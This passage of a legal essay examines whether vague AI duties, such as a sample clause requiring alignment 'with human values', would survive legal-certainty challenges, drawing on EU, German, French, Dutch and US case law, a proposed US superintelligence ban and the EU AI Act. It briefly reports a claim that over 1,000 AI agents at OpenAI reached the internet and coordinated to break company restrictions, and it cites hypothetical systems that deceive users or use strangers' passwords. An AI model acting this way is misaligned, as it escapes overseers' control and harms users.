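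The Commission had helped by publishing guidelines on how it calculates fines. EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, not just check whether the Commission acted within its powers. An AI regulator with similar guidelines and court review could probably defend a very wide range of penalties.

But Degussa was uncertain only about the size of its fine. It knew that fixing prices was illegal, and it admitted doing so from 1992 to 1997. A developer accused under the sample clause might not know whether it had broken the law at all, and guidelines on calculating fines wouldn't help it find out.

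### The consultants who helped a cartel

*AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) is the most worrying of these cases for a company facing a broad law, because the Court of Justice let the Commission apply an old prohibition in what looked like a new way. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, didn't make or sell heat stabilisers, which are used in plastics, but it helped their producers run two cartels between 1993 and 2000. It organised meetings, collected sales figures and offered to mediate when the producers quarrelled.

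The EU treaties prohibit "agreements" and "concerted practices" between companies that restrict competition. AC-Treuhand argued that these words covered only the companies that had agreed to stop competing, and it had never competed with them. No EU court had ruled against a consultancy for such services at the time. In a 2003 decision about another cartel, the Commission had accepted that acting against a company in this role was to some extent new. It had fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 for that earlier cartel, according to Global Compliance News' *European Court of Justice confirms fines for cartel facilitators* (2015). This time it imposed two fines of €174,000.

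The Court of Justice upheld them. Nothing in the treaty limited the prohibition to companies active in the affected market, and judges had long interpreted "agreement" and "concerted practice" broadly. The Court also relied on principles it had set out in *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), another cartel case. Judges may clarify an offence gradually, case by case, if the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. How much a company should foresee depends partly on the law's text, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it addresses. Professionals are used to acting cautiously, so the Court expects them to take special care when judging the legal risks of their work.

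The Court also pointed to a 1980 decision on Italian glassmakers, in which the Commission had found that a consultancy broke the same rule. Nothing in the Commission's later decisions suggested that it had changed its mind. AC-Treuhand should therefore have expected to lose, after taking legal advice if necessary.

Some lawyers found this unconvincing. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) called the finding on foreseeability "rather questionable" and invited readers to compare the treaty's wording with the facts. The Court had also declined to follow its adviser, Advocate General Wahl, as Lamadrid and Villiers had expected (*ECJ Judgment in AC-Treuhand (C-194/14 P)*, 2015). One decision from 1980 is weak evidence of a settled practice, particularly if the Commission still considered the idea partly new in 2003.

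The result is easier to defend given what AC-Treuhand knew. Its clients were paying it to help them fix prices and divide up customers, which any competition lawyer would have recognised as illegal. The only uncertainty was whether helpers were liable too. A developer that helped a client build an AI system to steal from strangers would be in a similar position.

The broadcasters in *Fox* had more success than the consultancy in *AC-Treuhand* in challenging a regulator's new reading of an old law, but they could point to the FCC's earlier guidance. The European Commission had never told consultants that they could help a cartel. An AI regulator would find it harder to rely on *AC-Treuhand* if it had published guidance suggesting that the conduct was allowed.

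### When a prosecution goes further than the law

The Strasbourg court has been stricter in recent cases from Türkiye. The Turkish government blamed the Gülen movement, a religious and educational network, for a failed coup in 2016, and prosecutors charged many alleged followers with belonging to an armed organisation. Courts often convicted people solely because they had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption*. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Strasbourg court held that this approach violated the principle of foreseeability because it effectively made installing the app a crime.

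On 5 May 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Türkiye again in *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). Turkish courts had convicted Şaban Yasak in 2018 under the same article of the criminal code. A smaller panel of the court found no violation in 2024, but the Grand Chamber, its largest panel, disagreed by 11 votes to six (European Criminal Bar Association, *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye*, 2026). Yeşil (2026), in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, reads the judgment as extending the 2023 ruling.

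The ByLock ruling suggests a limit on how even a clearly worded alignment law could be enforced. Suppose a law made it a crime to release a system knowing that it would deceive its users. A prosecutor might treat a failed deception test as automatic proof, without showing what the developer knew. The developer could argue that the prosecutor had turned failing a test into a crime, although the legislature had written a narrower offence.

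### Why European courts seldom strike down vague laws

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine have similar implications, and that both require definitions precise enough for people to tell clearly whether a case is covered. That is a good rule for drafting laws, but the Court of Justice would have had to reject "serious negligence" if it had applied the rule literally. In practice, the European and American approaches differ most in what courts do about an unclear law.

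| Issue | US federal courts | European courts |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy for an unclear law | Can refuse to enforce the whole law | The Court of Justice can invalidate an EU law but usually interprets it; the Strasbourg court can only find that a country violated someone's rights |
| Power to clarify | Can narrow federal laws but can't rewrite state laws | The Court of Justice can give an EU law one meaning for every member state |
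| Officials' discretion | Criminal laws need at least minimal guidelines for enforcement | The law must define the discretion clearly enough to prevent arbitrary treatment |
| What companies must do | Read business regulations in advance and ask the regulator if necessary | Take legal advice and special care |

The Court of Justice's power to clarify the law probably explains much of the difference between the European and American approaches. When the Ninth Circuit considered California's law on children's privacy, it couldn't impose its own definition of "well-being" on the state's courts. The Court of Justice could define "serious negligence" for national courts in a single paragraph. European courts also accept gradual clarification by judges as an ordinary part of criminal law, whereas Justice Gorsuch objects that it transfers the legislature's job to judges.

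Companies can sometimes challenge an EU law early. The Court of Justice answered the shipping organisations' question even though they brought their case before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and before Britain had adopted any measures to do so. So having to wait for a fine before complaining can't be the only reason European laws survive.

The Court of Justice would probably try to interpret "human values" in the sample clause before considering whether to invalidate the clause. It has interpreted a similar phrase in trade mark law, which bars marks that are contrary to "accepted principles of morality". The EU's trade mark office had used this rule to refuse to register *Fack Ju Göhte*, the title of a popular German film comedy, because it sounded like an insult to the poet Goethe. In *Constantin Film v EUIPO* (2020), the Court explained that the phrase refers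 to a society's fundamental moral values at the time, as shown by social consensus. It annulled the refusal, partly because the film's title hadn't caused controversy among German-speaking audiences.

A legislature could cite this case as proof that judges can apply a phrase about values. But the film company risked losing a trade mark, not paying a heavy fine, and the Court had evidence of how one public had reacted to one title. An AI developer would have to find a consensus across the whole EU before releasing its system. Belgium and the Netherlands allow doctors to help some patients die, while Poland punishes people who assist a suicide, so there may be no European consensus on how an AI should answer questions about assisted dying.

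Schuett identifies a related problem in some definitions of artificial intelligence. They explain "intelligence" by referring to "goals", which replaces one difficult term with another. The sample clause does much the same when it says a system must be aligned with "human values".

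## How much more precise must a law be when it punishes?

In Europe, the sample clause would be much easier to challenge if violating it carried a prison sentence. Under the general principle of legal certainty, judges can often make a vague phrase sufficiently clear by interpreting it. Criminal law has a stricter rule, *lex certa*, which limits how much of an offence's definition judges can supply afterwards.

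### Why crimes need clearer definitions

A law that punishes must be more precise partly because a criminal conviction can take away years of a person's freedom, and partly because an elected legislature should decide what counts as a crime. If the offence is vague, the prosecutor or judge who interprets it is choosing whom the state may lock up.

In August 1935 the Nazi-led government of Danzig, a self-governing city under League of Nations protection, let judges punish acts that no law prohibited if they resembled an existing crime and deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". The Permanent Court of International Justice found in *Consistency of Certain Danzig Legislative Decrees with the Constitution of the Free City* (1935) that this violated the city's constitution. People couldn't know in advance what was punishable, because that depended on what each judge believed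 the public felt.

The sample clause is much less sinister, and a legislature would at least have voted for it. But a judge applying it in a criminal trial would similarly have to decide what humans value and then punish a developer whose system departed from it.

Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the state to punish an act only if a law made it punishable before it was committed. It also stops judges from stretching an offence beyond its wording. In one case, lower courts had convicted protesters of coercion for sitting down on the road to a military depot. Coercion required force or a threat, and the courts had treated sitting in the way as "force" because of its psychological effect on drivers. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the protesters' favour, holding that this stretched the word too far.

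### When a fine counts as a punishment

A legislature might try to avoid these requirements by calling the penalty an administrative fine. The European Court of Human Rights closed off that route in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about Dutch conscripts whom the army had punished under its disciplinary rules. The court looks at three things, now known as the Engel criteria:

1. whether national law classifies the offence as criminal
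2. the nature of the offence
3. how severe a penalty the person risked

An offence counts as criminal if national law calls it criminal. Otherwise, either of the other two criteria can be enough. Two of the conscripts had risked months in a disciplinary unit over articles in a soldiers' magazine, so the court treated their cases as criminal. Cornelis Engel had faced only two days of strict arrest, which the court considered too short to make his case criminal.

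Later cases showed that even a small fine can count as criminal. Germany had reclassified minor traffic offences as "regulatory" before it fined Abdulbaki Öztürk 60 marks for driving into a parked car. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the Strasbourg court still treated the offence as criminal because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. A large fine on an AI developer would probably count as criminal for the same reason, whatever the legislature called it.

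A company wouldn't necessarily get every protection of a criminal trial, though. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), which concerned a tax surcharge of about €300, the court distinguished the "hard core" of criminal law from penalties that carry little stigma, to which fair trial guarantees can apply less strictly. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the court accepted a €6 million fine for price fixing that a competition authority, not a judge, had imposed on a drug company. The fine was criminal in the Convention's sense, but the company could challenge it before courts with full power to review it.

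These two cases concerned procedure, and it is less clear whether the "hard core" distinction also lowers the standard for defining the offence. In *Žaja v. Croatia* (2016), the Strasbourg court found that an administrative fine violated Article 7 of the Convention. Customs officials had fined a man for driving a Czech-registered car into Croatia without paying duty, even though Croatian authorities had interpreted the exemption for non-residents inconsistently. So an AI developer could also rely on *lex certa* to challenge a fine. But the developer should expect less sympathy than a person facing prison, because judges expect companies to take legal advice, as the cartel cases show.

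National law can be stricter than the Convention. Germany's Constitutional Court applies Article 103(2) to regulatory fines as well as to crimes, so a German law that fined developers for "misaligned" systems would have to satisfy that article.

### Breach of trust in Germany

German law makes it a crime, called breach of trust, to violate a duty to look after someone else's financial interests and thereby cause a loss. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The wording could cover almost any bad business decision, and three groups of convicted managers argued that it was too vague.

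The Constitutional Court upheld the offence in June 2010 but required criminal courts to reduce the uncertainty in a broad offence as far as possible through their interpretation. They could not read one part of the definition so broadly that proving it automatically proved another. A court that found a breach of duty therefore had to establish separately that the breach had caused a loss, and normally had to state the loss as a sum of money.

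Two of the complaints failed, including one from a manager at the engineering company Siemens who had kept slush funds for bribes. The third, from managers of a Berlin mortgage bank who had approved a risky property loan, succeeded. The criminal courts had treated the risk as a loss without properly working out how much less the loan was worth than the amount the bank had lent.

This ruling would help a legislature defend a broad AI offence, provided the offence had several distinct parts. Suppose a law punished anyone who "breaches a duty to control an AI system and thereby causes serious injury". A German court would have to examine what the developer did and whether that caused the injury, and it couldn't infer the breach from the injury alone. The sample clause has only one part, alignment, so a court would have nothing else to check it against. German judges also had decades of earlier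 decisions on breach of trust to refine, but they would have none on alignment.

### Beef labels and who writes the crime

The legislature had defined the offence loosely in the 2010 case. In 2016, the Constitutional Court considered an offence that the legislature had barely defined.

Germany's Beef Labelling Act set a penalty of up to a year in prison for violating EU rules on beef labels. But a violation was a crime only if a ministry had issued a regulation applying the penalty to that rule. Someone reading the Act could tell that some violations could be crimes, but not which ones.

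A Berlin court doubted that this was constitutional and referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which declared the provision void in September 2016. Parliament had to decide what to punish, even if the ministry's regulation was clear to a butcher who looked it up. In 2020 the court upheld a similar arrangement in the food and feed code, which tied the ministry's choice more closely to conduct that the statute described.

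Under the 2016 decision, a German court would probably reject a statute that kept the sample clause's phrase "aligned with human values" and imprisoned developers who violated an expert agency's detailed definition of it. The definition might solve the notice problem, but agency officials, rather than the legislature, would have written the crime.

American law is less strict about this. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of shepherds who had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without a permit. The secretary of agriculture had written the permit rule, but Congress had made violating such rules a crime and set the penalty. A US agency could therefore do more than a German ministry to make a vague AI offence precise enough to enforce, although Justice Gorsuch's opinions suggest he would want Congress to define more of the offence itself.

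### Sexual harassment in France

France's Constitutional Council struck down the offence of sexual harassment in 2012 because its definition was too vague. Since 2002 the penal code had punished "harassing others with the aim of obtaining favours of a sexual nature" with up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Earlier versions had required the offender to abuse his authority through means such as orders, threats or pressure, but the legislature removed those requirements to cover more victims.

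Gérard Ducray, a former deputy mayor convicted of harassing municipal employees, challenged the law. On 4 May 2012, in Decision 2012-240 QPC, the Council held that the offence violated the principle that the law must define crimes, because the law didn't specify what made conduct harassment. It annulled the offence with immediate effect, which ended pending prosecutions. Women's groups were furious that people who had already reported harassment lost their cases.

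Parliament passed a replacement in August. It defined harassment mainly as repeatedly imposing on a person sexual remarks or behaviour that either violate their dignity by being degrading or humiliating, or create an intimidating, hostile or offensive situation. It also covered a single instance of serious pressure to obtain a sexual act. Applying these words still requires judgment, but they describe what the offender does and the effect on the victim.

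The old offence required the aim of obtaining sexual favours, which a court can determine, but it was still annulled because the law didn't define the conduct itself. A French legislature therefore couldn't be confident that adding "knowingly" or "with the aim of profit" would prevent a vague AI offence from being annulled. People who want strict AI laws also have reason to care about vagueness, because if a court annulled a criminal alignment duty after a serious incident, the developer responsible could escape conviction along with everyone else charged under it.

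### Duties of care in the Netherlands

Dutch law has allowed much broader offences. The Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road, and courts regularly convict drivers under it. The Soil Protection Act required anyone whose activities might pollute the soil to take all measures that could reasonably be expected of them, and a deliberate breach could lead to prison.

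Dutch judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament for violating the national constitution, so defendants usually rely on Article 7 of the Convention. The Dutch Supreme Court set out its approach in *Krulsla* ("curly lettuce"), a food law case from 2000 in which it rejected the *lex certa* argument. The court accepted that some vagueness is unavoidable, since a legislature can't foresee every way people will cause harm, and a law that tried to list them all would become unreadable. It also expected professionals to find out what rules apply to their business.

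The duties that have worked best concern physical dangers. A driver knows what a collision is, and a factory owner knows that solvent shouldn't leak into the ground. Even so, Dutch administrative courts have often let authorities enforce general environmental duties only against conduct that unmistakably breaches them.

The Dutch legislature has also limited when breaching a general duty can be punished. When it merged most of its environmental laws in 2024, it kept a very general duty to take sufficient care of the physical environment but didn't make breaching it a crime. The crime is breaking a narrower ban on activities that cause or threaten significant harm. Under Dutch financial law, advisers have a general duty to take their clients' legitimate interests into account, but the regulator can't fine them directly for breaching it. If there is an evident abuse, the regulator can order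 the adviser to change its conduct, and can fine the adviser if it disobeys.

An alignment duty could work the same way. A regulator might order a developer to stop its system from logging in with strangers' passwords, and punish it only if it ignored the order. The developer would then know what it had to do before it risked a penalty. This would protect people less well, because the first developer to cause a particular kind of harm would get a warning instead of a penalty.

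### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law that could send people to prison based on a broad description of an AI system. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, which usually means theoretical AI that far surpasses people.

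The bill would ban a superintelligent system even if it obeyed every instruction, so it doesn't create an alignment duty. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the ban as a response to systems that humans can't control. One of its examples is a group of more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

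Under the bill, people could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution. The penalties also cover attempts. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but its wording is a useful test of what a criminal court could do with a broad description of AI.

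The sponsors' definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar published a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defined it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text published on 23 September covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

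The difference between "match" and "beat" could decide whether products already on sale are illegal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The term generally refers to AI that equals human reasoning. Such a system would "match" human performance, so Astra might have been illegal under the September summary on the day it was released. Under a definition that requires a system to beat humans, it would be legal unless it was also better than people at most tasks.

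### Clear and unclear cases

| System | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | Beats humans in most domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program that defeats every human player | Not covered, because chess is one task | Not covered |
| A system that outperforms the best experts in all intellectual work | Covered | Covered |
| A system that equals experts in most fields but surpasses them in none | Probably covered | Not covered |
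| A chatbot that writes, translates and codes better than an average adult but often fails at long projects | Unclear | Unclear |

The chatbot is a hard case because neither version, as reported, specifies which humans to compare it with. It could easily be better than an average adult at translating Portuguese contracts but worse than a professional translator. Few systems qualify if "human" means the best person in each field, but if it means an ordinary adult, a chatbot could qualify by being decent at many things that most people have never learned.

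It is also unclear how to count cognitive tasks. Nobody has a complete list of them, so "most" is hard to apply, even though it suggests more than half and therefore sounds more precise than "a broad range." One expert could count legal work as a single domain in which the chatbot performs worse than lawyers. Another could divide it into 50 tasks, such as finding precedents and checking citations, and conclude that the chatbot outperforms lawyers on 40 of them. The phrase "domains or tasks" seems to allow either method.

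Even a single task can give different results. A system might solve a problem once in ten attempts, or beat a human who has an hour but lose to one who has a week. A developer can measure all of this, but it first has to know which measurement counts under the law.

The phrase "can easily be modified" is also uncertain, because "easily" could mean an afternoon's work for a hobbyist or a month's work for a laboratory's best engineers. In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), a federal appeals court struck down a city's ban on named assault weapons that extended to models with "slight modifications or enhancements". Gun owners couldn't tell how much modification was slight. A developer would have an even harder time, because it would also have to know what the modified system could do.

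### How American and European courts would probably respond

A US court would apply its stricter vagueness standard because the bill is a criminal law. The government's best argument would be that, as Justice Holmes wrote in *Nash*, the law often makes people's freedom depend on a matter of degree. The AI system would be real, unlike the imaginary crimes in *Johnson*, so experts could test it in front of a jury. A company that set out to build a machine better than everyone at everything could hardly claim to be surprised by a prosecution, and the ban on attempts would plainly cover its efforts.

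A company that only wanted its next chatbot to be somewhat better than the last would have a stronger defence. As in *Johnson*, the court would face two uncertainties at once, because the law wouldn't specify how to measure human performance or how broadly a system had to reach it. The court could narrow the published definition to systems that clearly surpass skilled people in nearly all intellectual work, much as the Supreme Court narrowed the fraud law in *Skilling*. It would have more trouble with "match or exceed" across "a broad range", because it would have to invent both the comparison and the number of domains.

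If a European parliament copied the ban, prosecutors could argue that the definition is clear for the great majority of AI systems, such as spam filters and chess programs. This would help under *Cantoni*, as would the fact that every laboratory near the limit can afford lawyers. But a definition that is clear mainly for systems nobody would prosecute gives little guidance. German judges could try to make it more precise, but they would have no case law to start from. A French court might see the same gap as in the harassment law, because the ban would set a definite penalty without clearly defining what it forbids.

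The bill's other definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Destruction" is fairly clear. It would be very hard to prove without a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court explained in *Fox* that difficulty of proof doesn't make a law vague. "Disempowerment" is looser. The September summary included "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, which might cover a system that can write persuasive propaganda.

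Another provision could cover many ordinary systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one. If that capacity were enough for a conviction, prosecutors could choose whom to charge from most of the industry. Judge Wu objected to the prosecution of Lori Drew for the same reason. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

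The strength of the vagueness objection depends on what the provision does. Stan describes another of these characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign. A vague list of warning signs does little harm if officials use it only to decide which systems to examine, but it would be much harder to defend as the definition of a crime.

### A number in the same bill

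The bill also contains a much more precise rule. It would pause work on advanced AI systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations).

A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25, and the pause would apply. Developers could still argue about whether to count failed training runs or later adjustments, but a legislature could settle that by adding one sentence to the law.

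The number is a poor measure of danger. A company could stay just below the limit and still produce a system that steals from strangers, and a harmless system could exceed it. A legislature that wants a rule clear enough to justify prison for breaking it may have to accept some of this mismatch, as it does with speed limits.

The pause's end is much vaguer than its beginning. According to Stan, it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Unless the department formally declared the pause over, engineers at a company that resumed training after the first rules came out could go to prison if a judge found those rules unclear.

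## How precise are the technology duties already in force in the EU?

The EU's AI Act already contains broadly worded duties with very large fines attached. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. No article orders developers to align their systems, but several rely on open-textured terms:

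| Duty | Open-textured wording | Maximum fine | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5: don't manipulate people into harmful decisions | "materially", "appreciably", "significant harm" | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 5: don't supply systems that make nude images of real people without consent | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | €35 million or 7% | 2 December 2026 |
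| Article 9: manage the risks of "high-risk" systems | "acceptable" residual risk | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks from the most capable models | "systemic risk", "mitigate" | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, but Article 99, which sets the first three ceilings, generally applies the lower one to small companies. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion for manipulation. It could be fined up to €1.5 billion for ignoring systemic risks under Article 101, which covers general-purpose models.

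Some duties began before anyone could fine a company for breaching them. The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025 and Article 55 since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Article 9. It will apply from December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

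### Wording borrowed from older laws

To prove a breach of the manipulation ban, an authority has to show that a system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have had the aim or effect of "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. They must also have led people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and have caused, or been reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

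Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry customers into buying. If this leads a pensioner to put her life savings into a worthless investment, the ban plainly covers the case. If it leads a shopper to spend €15 on headphones, the harm is probably too small. A €600 loss falls in between, and the text doesn't specify whether the harm depends on the sum or on what the customer can afford.

An American judge might compare the EU ban's wording with "materially detrimental", which the Ninth Circuit found too vague in California's law on children's privacy. The EU ban is easier to defend because an authority must prove several things, not just a harm that it considers material. Much of the wording also comes from a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which defines distorting a consumer's behaviour in almost the same terms. Judges have applied that definition to traders for years,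 so a developer's lawyer can consult their decisions. The directive gives less help with "significant harm", which the AI Act added, or with "purposefully", which is an odd word for a system that learned to deceive during training without anyone intending it.

Article 9 borrows from EU law on medical devices. A developer of a high-risk system has to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who decides this. In practice the developer judges first, and an authority might disagree later.

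A heart pump manufacturer can weigh the chance of a fatal failure against the number of patients the pump keeps alive. A company selling software that ranks job applicants faces a less familiar trade-off. Its software might wrongly reject 4% of qualified applicants over 50 and 3% of younger ones, and closing that gap might mean rejecting more qualified people overall. Engineers can measure these rates, but they can't use them to determine how much unfairness is acceptable. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern about applying the phrase "best interests of children" outside family law.

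The new ban on nude images gives developers more guidance. It plainly covers an app sold for undressing people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse. This second part resembles a duty of care. People can dispute whether a filter that stops 98% of attempts is adequate, but the event it must prevent is defined. The legislature also settled one marginal case by specifying that editing a picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown.

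### Testing Article 55

Article 55 is probably the closest EU law comes to a general duty to keep powerful AI under control. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Evaluation and reporting are mostly process duties. The duty to mitigate is the easiest for a developer to call vague.

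A European court would apply the foreseeability test, and because fines this large probably count as criminal, the developer could also invoke *lex certa*.

A developer can find out fairly easily whether Article 55 applies to it. The Act's definition isn't much help, because it covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, which change every few months. But Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the same figure as in the Sanders bill. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, but the developer would learn of its duties from that decision.

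The definition of systemic risk is less precise. Under Article 3, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

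These conditions exclude more than the last phrase suggests. One AI system that steals one stranger's savings doesn't create a systemic risk, because the harm doesn't spread. A model might well create one if it tends to use any password it finds and thousands of companies have built it into their products. An accurate answer about assisted dying probably falls outside the definition, even if a regulator thinks the answer harms society, because much weaker models can give the same answer and the risk is therefore not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The sample clause has no similar conditions to exclude such cases.

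The filter also gives developers arguments. A company could claim that stealing passwords isn't "specific" to its advanced model either, because an older model could do it clumsily. It could also argue that, under a literal reading, a threat to public health counts only if it significantly affects the *market*. A court would probably reject the second argument, because the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to exclude a pandemic that didn't disrupt trade. The first is more serious, and a court might have to decide whether a large improvement in an old ability makes the risk a new one.

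Even when the developer and the Commission agree that a risk is systemic, Article 55 doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce it. Suppose tests show that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 2% of attempts, and new safeguards cut this to 0.5%. The developer has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission might still want 0.1%, or object to the release. Article 55 lacks even Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

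A cautious developer can usually respond by testing and restricting more, but not always, because the protected interests include fundamental rights, among them the freedom to receive information. A model that refuses every question about infectious diseases would be safer in one respect but might interfere with that freedom.

Article 101 reduces this uncertainty by allowing fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The Court of Justice could use that condition as it used "serious negligence" in *Intertanko*, and ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. A company would almost certainly lose if it never tested whether its model could help with weapons, or if it found a serious danger and released the model without any safeguards. A company that followed common industry practice, and was fined because the Commission wanted one further measure,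 would have a much better case. Even then, a court could cancel the fine and leave Article 55 in force.

A developer can look for more detail in Commission guidelines, harmonised standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models, but none of these is the law itself. Guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act, which the Court of Justice can reject. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, and a company that doesn't can show compliance in another way. Developers can rely on the code of practice until a standard exists, and those that reject the code must show that they comply by other adequate means. The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU. The amended Article 56 in the Future of Life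 Institute's copy omits that power and has the Commission assess whether the code covers the duties and publish its view.

The code still matters for foreseeability, because companies bound by Article 55 can hardly claim not to know about the code. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists misalignment with human intent or values among the possible sources of loss of control. A developer therefore has notice that the Commission expects it to look for misalignment, but less notice of how much misalignment it may leave in place, because companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the code.

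### Too vague, or flexible enough?

Critics have objected to both the Act and the guidance. In 2023 the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised a draft of Article 9 that required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this unworkable and preferred a reasonableness standard, which would let developers weigh costs against benefits. The final text requires developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which is narrower but still doesn't mention cost. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, partly because it believed the code created legal uncertainty for developers. Meta had an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but several of its competitors signed the code, so they evidently found it workable.

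In recital 12 of the Act, the legislature explains that the definition of an AI system should provide legal certainty and also enough flexibility to keep up with rapid technical change. Flexible wording has some merit. A list of dangerous abilities written in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would probably have missed AI agents that break into other companies' computers. A reference to harm to "public security" covers them without an amendment.

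But the need for flexibility doesn't justify every gap. New technology can explain why a legislature doesn't list each risk in advance, but Article 9 also leaves out who decides whether a risk is acceptable, which the legislature could have settled in a few words.

The EU institutions have accepted part of the criticism. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, one of its main reasons was that the standards meant to explain them weren't ready. The legislature also rewrote Article 4, on training staff to understand AI. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and the article expressly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples. The new version is easier to follow,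 but a company could also comply with it by doing very little.

### Zalando and the uncounted shoppers

EU judges have considered legal certainty in a similar law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including one to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", and companies that breach their duties can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so one of the biggest AI companies already has a duty in Europe that uses the word "well-being". That word was part of the reason parts of California's law failed.

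No judge has decided whether that duty is clear enough. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the German fashion retailer disputed a narrower question, how to count its users. It had published a figure of about 83.3 million users but attributed only 30.8 million (37%) to the part of its site where other companies sell goods, which was the only part that made Zalando an online platform. The Commission counted all 83.3 million and designated the site as a very large online platform.

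The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed with the Commission on 3 September 2025. A person who sees other sellers' information counts as an active user, even without buying anything. Zalando couldn't show which visitors had not seen it.

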